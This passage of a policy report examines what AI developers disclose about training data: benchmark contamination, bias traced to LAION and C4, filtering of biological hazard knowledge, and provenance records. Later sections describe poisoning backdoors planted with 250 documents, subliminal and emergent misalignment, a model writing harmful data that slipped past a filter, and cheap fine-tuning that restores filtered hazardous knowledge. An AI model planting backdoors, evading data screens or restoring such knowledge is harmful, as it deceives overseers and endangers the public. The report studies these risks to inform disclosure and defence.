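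Outsiders therefore still can't interpret the scores other developers kept reporting. A June 2026 table from R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. By OpenAI's count, about 82 of the 500 problems have serious flaws. A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them, or OpenAI may have judged the problems too harshly, and outsiders can't tell which from the score alone.

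### What developers disclose now

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers and found adequate information on whether test questions had leaked into the training data for only nine. Four had made their training data public, and the other five had published an analysis of leaks or described how they filtered out test questions. This standard was lenient, since the researchers did not assess the quality of the methods.

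Practice has not clearly improved since. Spiesberger and colleagues found that newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer readers to older documents. For example, the decontamination section in Anthropic's system cards shrank from about four pages for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to less than a page for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The contents list of the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no such section, although individual test results can still have their own notes.

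The trend isn't uniform even within one company. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes contamination as a major theme of the card's capabilities chapter. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's answers with the original fix and rate how likely the answer was to have been memorised. This is more informative than a statement about filtering because it examines the answers that determine the score.

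*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a general rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include leakage checks, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

### What each level of disclosure allows

Collection dates are the easiest useful disclosure for a developer to make. If the developer collected all of its data before a test existed, the test's questions can't have leaked into it. The dates must cover every training stage, because post-training data may be newer than the web crawl, and the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles were in post-training data. For older tests, dates provide almost no evidence of whether the questions leaked.

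A decontamination statement is far more useful if it gives the method and the threshold. Readers can't check a statement that says only "We removed test questions from the data." Anthropic described its procedure for Opus 4.5 in enough detail for Spiesberger and colleagues to reproduce it on Olmo 3's data, where it removed under 1% of the semantic duplicates. The best statement would also list the stages searched, the number of questions found in each benchmark and the score without them, which would give the reader an estimate of c. Readers would still have to trust the developer to report honestly and work carefully. The Olmo team had also published its decontamination method, which missed half of a benchmark.

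A membership query suits this task better than most others because the evaluator has the text of every question and can submit them all. The answers depend on the matching rule, so the developer would have to disclose that too. A query that found similar texts would catch more duplicates, but it would need to return many results. The researchers found that the closest match was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, while 75.9% had a semantic duplicate among their hundred closest matches. Queries are also risky for secret tests because they show the developer the questions.

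Only full access would have let an outsider find the ZebraLogic leak with certainty, choose the matching rule and check the developer's own figures. The computation required is manageable. Xu and colleagues indexed their 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, and Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips for their 260 gigabytes. Searching by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, takes much more computation per gigabyte, which is why they sampled the pretraining data. Openness can, however, make a developer's model look worse than others. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since it is one of the few models that anyone can check.

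### Private and newly written tests

Evaluators could avoid much of this by using questions that no corpus contains. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshed tests. For a new model and a new test, this is a good argument against demanding disclosure. An evaluator who writes questions after the developer finishes the corpus only needs to know when it was finished.

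A new test becomes less reliable over time. Zhang and colleagues note that running a test through a developer's service sends the developer the questions, which it may store and use to train later models. Replacing the questions each time is expensive and makes it hard to compare scores from year to year. A new test also doesn't help anyone interpret scores on the public benchmarks that developers continue to advertise.

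Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. If a test is private, everyone else has to trust its owner to find such faults, and the developer and the owner each have something to keep secret from the other. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments, intended to build trust in proprietary benchmarks.

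## Tracing bias to the training data

To trace bias, an evaluator has to connect the training data to the model's behavior, whereas checking for a test question only requires looking in the data. Suppose an image generator draws nearly every engineer as a man. Its training images may include few women, or many women but few captioned with the word "engineer". The data could also be balanced in both respects, with the skew arising in training. The evaluator therefore needs to know who is represented in the data, how the data portrays them, and whether the model reproduces the pattern.

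### Gender in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public set of about 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl, and developers have trained several well-known image models on it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find people throughout the set and label their apparent gender and race. Of the 200 million people who appeared large enough to label, the software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or in mixed groups. It labeled about 28% as White, four times as many as Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear racial label. The two human checkers often disagreed with each other about race, and the software agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

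To study how people were portrayed, the researchers collected the images whose captions included any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the whole set. Black people's share was 51% higher, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high, and White people's share was 22% lower.

They then tested whether models had learned the same associations. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they took the images whose captions used the word, left out those showing both sexes, and calculated the percentage that showed women. They compared this with whether CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, matched the word better to pictures of women or of men. A straight-line fit from these percentages explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across the categories, depending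 on the test pictures. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% and 64%. The fit was weaker on another list with more general words, and the results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

These percentages measure how well the data predicts which words lean male or female, not how strongly the model leans. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three occupations, and the model draws women 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The data predicts the model's output perfectly, even though the model doubles every deviation from an even split. The result is also a correlation, and Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of a larger LAION set, which the researchers assumed were similar to the one they studied.

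The researchers could have estimated the gender shares without full access, since a random sample of 4,000 people would give the percentage of men to within about 1.5 points. They needed full access for the comparison with the models because they included words that appeared as few as 100 times, and a 1% sample would contain such a word about once. Even so, their copy of the data was incomplete, because LAION distributes links rather than images, and about 9% of the links had stopped working by the time the team downloaded the images in 2022.

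A public summary that said "captioned images from the web" would have revealed none of this, but one that named LAION-400M would have let anyone study the dataset. Naming a public dataset takes only a few words and gives outsiders full access to the training data, provided that the developer also says how it filtered the dataset.

### Political content in text corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for politics. They randomly sampled the open corpora used to train three model families, excluding code, mathematics and text in other languages, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

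| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, examples to imitate | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

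The labelling models missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The post-training data had less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided.

The team then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting questionnaires, such as a proposal for free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each. For each of the eight policy issues the statements covered, the researchers compared the model's average position with the balance of supporting and opposing documents in its training data. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

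This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 is 0.46 to 0.98. The four pretraining and midtraining datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon 2's positions would probably match Olmo 3's data about as well as its own. The study shows that models and web text lean the same way, but it can't show that a particular corpus gave a particular model its views. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

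*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) addresses one rival explanation, that models simply reflect public opinion. On 32 US Supreme Court cases, the models' leanings strongly reflected those of their training data and did not correlate strongly with surveyed opinion. The study depended on a search tool that returned every document containing certain terms, which is more than a membership query provides.

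Sample access is enough to measure the overall lean. In a sample of 10,000 documents with the same shares of left- and right-leaning documents as Olmo 3's pretraining data, the ratio of left to right would be 1.77, with a margin from about 1.5 to 2.1. A summary that listed only languages and types of source would not show the lean. A list of web domains with their sizes might have shown its direction, because Ceron and colleagues also rated news sites by the known leaning of each outlet and found the same imbalance. That method doesn't help with post-training data, where the imbalance was largest, because little of that data comes from news sites.

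### The text that C4's filter removed

Sometimes bias comes from what the developer removed from the data. C4's developers deleted every web page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to filter a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made with every filter except this one, and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

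The researchers used a model trained on tweets to guess each document's dialect. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. Of 50 removed documents that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian", the researchers judged 36% and 22% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual.

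Only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 were in African American English. The removal rate implies that the share before the filter was about 0.11%. The filter made the shortage worse, but most of it was already in the crawl or came from earlier filters. A model trained on tweets may also fail to recognise the dialect in longer web pages.

The researchers needed the text from before the filter, so even full access to C4, which lacks the deleted pages, would not have been enough for this study. C4's makers had named the crawl and published the word list and their code, so anyone could repeat the filtering for a few thousand dollars of computing. A precise description can be enough to reconstruct what a filter did, while a summary that said "we removed offensive content" would have made this one sound harmless.

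### Languages, regions and sources

Coarse facts about training data are most useful for showing who is missing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages came from servers in the United States. Servers in India supplied only 3.4% as many, though India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. Server location is a rough guide to where authors live, since an Indian site may rent an American server. Still, an evaluator could reasonably decide, based on these figures, to test a model trained on C4 with questions about India.

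Breaking source shares down by language can reveal concentrations that a corpus-wide average would hide. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the web addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb, a large open web corpus, and its multilingual companion. State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones.

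The mix of outlets also changed, with the share of English state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rising from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. An outsider could have found all of this from a list of domains for each language and crawl date, without reading any pages.

The list would need to name the domains, because categories depend on who assigns them. In Li and colleagues' data, 58.3% of American state media pages count as government-controlled, only because a monitoring group in 2025 reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America. If a developer reported only the "independent" and "controlled" shares, readers could not revise such judgements.

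A list of domain names gives outsiders little idea of how a dataset portrays ethnic groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* tested a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. The test had 294,000 questions that made the model choose between ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points was only 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. Readers might guess from the outlets' names which had the smaller gap, but not how much smaller it was.

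Li and colleagues also had to read the articles to learn that Russia's English-language state media covered world affairs broadly while Ukraine's mostly covered Ukraine. A list of outlets would have shown that both countries' views were included, and probably that they disagreed about Crimea, but not this difference in scope.

### Whether a datasheet helps people notice

Even a good description of a dataset is useful only if readers act on it. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, including why and how someone collected it, what it contains and which uses might be unfair. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

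Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers the fictional job of building face recognition to help a jewellery chain spot thieves, along with 171 sample photographs. About 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All of them thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked, before they were asked about ethics.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Biased training data in particular was raised by nearly as many engineers without a datasheet (four) as with one (five). All the engineers could see the photographs, so those without a datasheet had another way to notice the skew. However, the four who considered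 replacing the dataset entirely all had a datasheet.

Conditions in Boyd's study were favourable. The datasheet stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd. Real documentation may disclose less about such flaws. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, based on interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, found current approaches "largely ad hoc and myopic". Asking directly also worked well in Boyd's study, where all eight engineers who had no datasheet and had not spoken up named a problem when asked in the interview afterwards.

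### Representative data and unbiased models

If Shen and colleagues are right that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, an evaluator could study a model's training data at length and learn little about the model.

The evidence suggests that a description of the training data is not enough to reveal a model's biases. A corpus could include every group in proportion and still portray some of them badly. Post-training can also add a bias that no description of the data would suggest. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Reward models trained to prefer true statements leaned left, even after the researchers removed explicitly political content from the data. Differences in style, such as more frequent use of "not" in false statements,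 did not explain most of the lean. A developer could accurately describe such data as non-political facts, and the description would not reveal the bias.

Bias can also enter after training. Li and colleagues found that when a model looked up a country's state media before answering questions about disputed territory, its answers shifted towards that country's claims.

A developer can give rare material more weight in training, but this only repeats what the dataset already contains. C4 has roughly 255,000 documents in African American English. If they are of average length, counting each one a hundred times would raise their share of the training text to about 6.5%, but the model would be training on the same documents repeatedly. Extra weight also doesn't change how a group is portrayed. If a developer counted every image of a Middle Eastern man ten times, the same proportion of those images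 would have crime-related captions.

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 had the same political lean before and after post-training, which is unsurprising because the political content of the post-training data was so one-sided. This result covers a single model family, and they cite earlier work that made models slightly less left-leaning through further training. A developer who set out to remove a lean from pretraining might therefore succeed without changing the skewed pretraining corpus.

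Evaluators cannot tell whether a model is biased just from how skewed or balanced its training corpus is. They have to test the model, and the data helps them choose the tests. According to Li and colleagues, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identified Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora and showed that further training on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Because Waight and colleagues changed the training data themselves, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. They also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive about China's leaders and institutions.

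The researchers got the idea for that test from open corpora, so they did not need the commercial developers' data to come up with it. This weakens the case for making every developer open its corpus, at least for biases that are common across the web. But the test can't show how much state media a given company trained on, or whether its filtering or post-training contributed to the difference.

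The remedy depends on those details. If a model handles African American English badly, the crawl may have contained little of it or the developer may have filtered it out, and test results would look the same in either case. If a filter is the cause, the developer can drop it, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends for filters based on word lists. If the crawl itself contains too little of such text, as C4's figures suggest, the developer will have to collect more.

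## Finding the sources of dangerous capabilities

The word list that deleted much African American English from C4 was a crude way to remove offensive pages. Developers now use similar filters to stop models from learning dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives virology papers as an example of training text that could make a model more helpful for harmful biology. Any large web corpus probably includes such papers, so an outsider should assume that a model has learned from them unless the developer removed them. The most useful facts are therefore what the developer removed and whether the finished model knows less as a result.

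Facts about the training data are less useful for predicting harmful behaviour, such as obeying a hidden command, because a model can learn such behaviour from text that looks harmless.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The filter targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and bioweapons. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves, so the test measures knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon.

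The filter had two steps. The first flagged documents containing at least two of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from research papers on the target subjects. In the second, a small classifier decided which flagged documents to remove. For pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million. For midtraining, the team removed 9.36% of one model's documents using the list alone and 4.96% of another's using both steps. Running both steps on all the data would have added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

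| Training data | Score on all questions | Score without guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Word list only, both stages | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Word list, plus classifier in midtraining | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The last column leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, filtering removed about half the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. In a harder version of the test, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

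Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models the material they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

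A run of ten thousand steps is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on may be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

The filter didn't help when the prompt contained the missing information. The team used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web might find such text, so an outsider should give less weight to a filter if the model has a search tool.

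### Other tests of data filtering

Anthropic reported a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared models trained with and without them. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop is a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, but that lead was small. Chen and colleagues left for future work whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

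Filtering appears to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering out medical documents left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering out individual medical tokens, including those in documents on other subjects, increased the factor from 30 to more than 7,000. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. A breakdown of a corpus by document topic would miss such fragments.

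Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect also grows with model size in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they compared laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein with the models' predictions. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins.

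The drop varied widely between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retrovirus sequences, so the correlation may have had more room to fall there. A developer could truthfully report that it had removed all viral proteins and that performance on viruses had dropped, yet the model might still be as useful as before for work on influenza.

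Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The viral sequences are public, so an attacker would not need to spend much to collect them.

A data filter is harder to judge without an unfiltered model for comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Black and colleagues later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, according to Maiwald and colleagues. Outsiders don't know how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so they can't tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

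### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

One such behaviour is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, though 100 were not. This held even though the largest models trained on over 20 times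 as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the researchers also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, so one planted early might fade.

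Like the harmful documents in corpus B, these would almost certainly not appear in a summary or a small random sample. Full access could be enough to find them, since an evaluator could search for pages that turn into random text.

### Harmful behaviour from harmless-looking data

In other experiments, the documents had nothing obviously wrong with them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, have it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

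The effect extends beyond numbers and pets. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes teacher models that passed on a liking for dolphins through faithful paraphrases of other text. The student model's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers used the same route to transfer a backdoor and a tendency to hack in simulated computer tasks, though success depended heavily on the set-up.

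It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models, because the evidence comes mostly from teachers and students built on the same model, and results across different models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. However, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also transferred a trait when they trained all of a small model's weights, although the trait disappeared later in training in most of those runs.

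Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which training a model on one bad habit makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues produced the effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning. A reviewer might notice that the code was insecure but would have little reason to expect the model to turn malicious in ordinary conversation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) offers the partial explanation that being generally misaligned fits the training data better than misbehaving only on the narrow task.

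Training data can pass a developer's screen for harmful content and still misalign a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small research model and a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned examples did little on their own but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of a similar kind. A developer that checks each dataset separately could therefore approve all of them and still end up with a backdoored model. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and did not test pretraining, so the risk at larger scale is unknown.

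Even full access to the corpus may not be enough to assess these effects. An evaluator could read every document and find none that looks harmful, because the harm comes from what a model learns from many documents together.

Full access to the training data could still help an evaluator decide which prompts to test. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misaligned models gave worse answers to prompts that resembled their training data, as measured by the original model's internal representations. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and bad behaviour was −0.73. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also cites methods for picking out the subliminal part of an otherwise benign dataset, but these are not yet dependable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes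 that data attribution cannot do so reliably.

The evaluator could also train a model on the data and test the result. This is feasible for fine-tuning data but expensive for pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

Developers could disclose which model generated their synthetic data. This supply-chain information (level 1b) would be easier to provide than the text itself and could be more useful. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the generating model for bad traits.

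### What to disclose about a filter

Developers currently disclose little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that this filtering was ineffective, which readers could not have learned from OpenAI's statement.

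A useful disclosure would cover five things:

- The target. "Harmful content" could mean slurs or virology. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to keep papers on offensive cybersecurity, so their filter offers no assurance about hacking. The disclosure should also give the unit removed, since filtering documents and filtering tokens had very different effects.
- Error rates on labelled examples. These are the share of target documents the filter caught and the share of flagged documents that were on target, along with a description of the examples.
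- The share of data removed, separately for each training stage.
- The stages covered. In the protein experiments, less than 1.5 billion tokens of viral data undid the effect of pretraining on about 315 billion filtered tokens. One unfiltered later stage might do the same to a language model.
- Tests of the resulting model, ideally against an unfiltered one, with results for each subject, after fine-tuning, and with the information supplied in the prompt.

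The tests matter most because the other figures can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of the target documents in their labelled set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. These figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the harmless documents. It flagged 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus. The rates differ because the labelled set was full of biology papers and other hard cases. An error rate therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know what was in the set.

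Chen and colleagues were similarly surprised by their best classifier, which scored 0.96 on labelled examples, using a measure that combines false positives and false negatives and where 1 is perfect. When they added it as a second step after a classifier that had scored 0.94, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the labelled examples, which a language model had written.

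The share of data a filter removes also doesn't predict its effect well. O'Brien and colleagues' two midtraining filters produced similar scores, although one removed nearly twice as many documents. In a protein model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries made the drop in performance on viral proteins only 1.6 times as large. The share is mainly useful for checking other claims, since a developer that removed almost nothing probably didn't remove a whole subject.

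Few developers would train an unfiltered copy of their largest model just for comparison. They could instead train two smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, as Anthropic did, and report the difference. If filtering has more effect on larger models, this comparison would understate the benefit for the largest model, which is a safer error than overstating it.

### The security cost of disclosure

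Detailed disclosure can also help people misuse a model. To restore dangerous knowledge to a model, an attacker would want the documents that a filter removed, and fine-tuning on them takes few resources. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the data they removed, but this gives limited protection because the corpus was public and they released their filtering code. Maiwald and colleagues went further by also withholding their models and fine-tuning code. They acknowledged that their main finding could be hazardous but published it because it shows the need for other safeguards.

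Publishing the filter itself carries a different risk, because someone trying to get poisoned documents past a developer could practise against it. In the experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, the model that wrote the harmful data succeeded after practising against the experiment's filter.

A developer can disclose all five facts without publishing a removed document or a working classifier, but some details could still be too specific. An attacker would learn where the model is most useful from a score for each family of viruses, so a developer might publish only the overall score and leave the rest to confidential review. But an attacker can't do much with the share of documents removed or the stages a filter covered, and these are among the facts developers most often leave out.

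Companies have reasons for secrecy besides security. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies hide details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright worries. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists "information that could enable threat actors" and proprietary company information among the reasons for its redactions. If developers gave the reason for each omission, outsiders could more easily challenge those made for commercial reasons.

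### Testing capabilities directly

An outsider who wants to know whether a model can help someone grow a virus could test it. If the model answers expert questions correctly, it doesn't matter what the developer filtered out of the training data. A test can also include the search tools that real users have, which a description of the training data can't account for. Capability tests should therefore come before training data disclosure when assessing hazardous knowledge.

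A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may only be suppressing it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tests of biology knowledge. Only fine-tuning revealed that the models with circuit breaking still had the knowledge.

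An evaluator who can download the model can repeat this check, often for under $100. Someone who can only use the model through a chat window can't, so a good disclosure about the filter may be the best evidence available. Whether knowledge is suppressed or was never learned matters even for a closed model, because a cleverly worded prompt might get past a safeguard and extract suppressed knowledge, but not facts the model never learned.

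Direct tests are least effective at detecting backdoors. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally without the trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would find nothing wrong. Knowing which vendors, websites and models supplied the data would give the tester a much smaller set of documents to search first, though it would not reveal the phrase.

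## Establishing where the data came from

A tester who wants to search the documents from one vendor or website first needs a record of who supplied each document. Rights holders need the same provenance record to find out who took their work and on what terms, and police need it to trace illegal images to whoever posted them. The record usually disappears piece by piece as data passes from one organisation to the next, and developers rarely destroy it on purpose.

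### From web page to training run

Suppose someone posts a photograph on a web page that forbids commercial use. A crawler copies the page and records its address and the date, but it can't record whether the person who posted the photograph took it or copied it from someone else. The record may therefore be incomplete before any AI developer sees it.

Next, someone extracts images and captions from the crawl to make a dataset. LAION, the non-profit that made LAION-400M, discarded the pictures after scoring how well they matched their captions, according to its *Questions, answered*. Each user therefore has to download the pictures from the links and may find different ones. The line forbidding commercial use is also gone, because it was on the page and not in the caption. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), an audit of a similar dataset called DataComp CommonPool, recommends that future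 releases include the page where each sample appeared.

Someone else then filters the dataset. If the lighthouse picture appeared on two sites, removing duplicates leaves one address, which may belong to the site that copied it. The filtered version often gets a new name and licence label. A developer then mixes it with other datasets and trains a model, whose weights contain no list of sources. Unless the developer logged which version of each dataset went into each stage, its own staff may not know whether the model was trained on the picture.

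A minimum provenance record would therefore include:

- the source, meaning the address of the page as well as the file, or the vendor or model that supplied the text
- the date of collection
- the collector
- the crawl version, since two Common Crawl snapshots can differ greatly
- the licence, both the dataset's and the original source's
- the changes, such as filtering, translation or rephrasing.

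A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would be a useful addition because it shows whether the content at a link has changed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar minimum for each part of a corpus, and a log of who approved exceptions for particular sources. OASIS, a standards body, has formed a committee to write a cross-industry standard for such records.

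### The Data Provenance Initiative

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers, traces public datasets back to their sources by hand. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub listed no licence for more than 70% of these datasets. Of the Hugging Face licence labels the team checked, 66% put the dataset in a different category of permitted use from the one its author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

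The team searched papers, websites and code repositories, and cut the share of datasets with no identified licence from over 72% to 30%. Most of the missing licences therefore existed, but whoever repackaged the data had not copied them.

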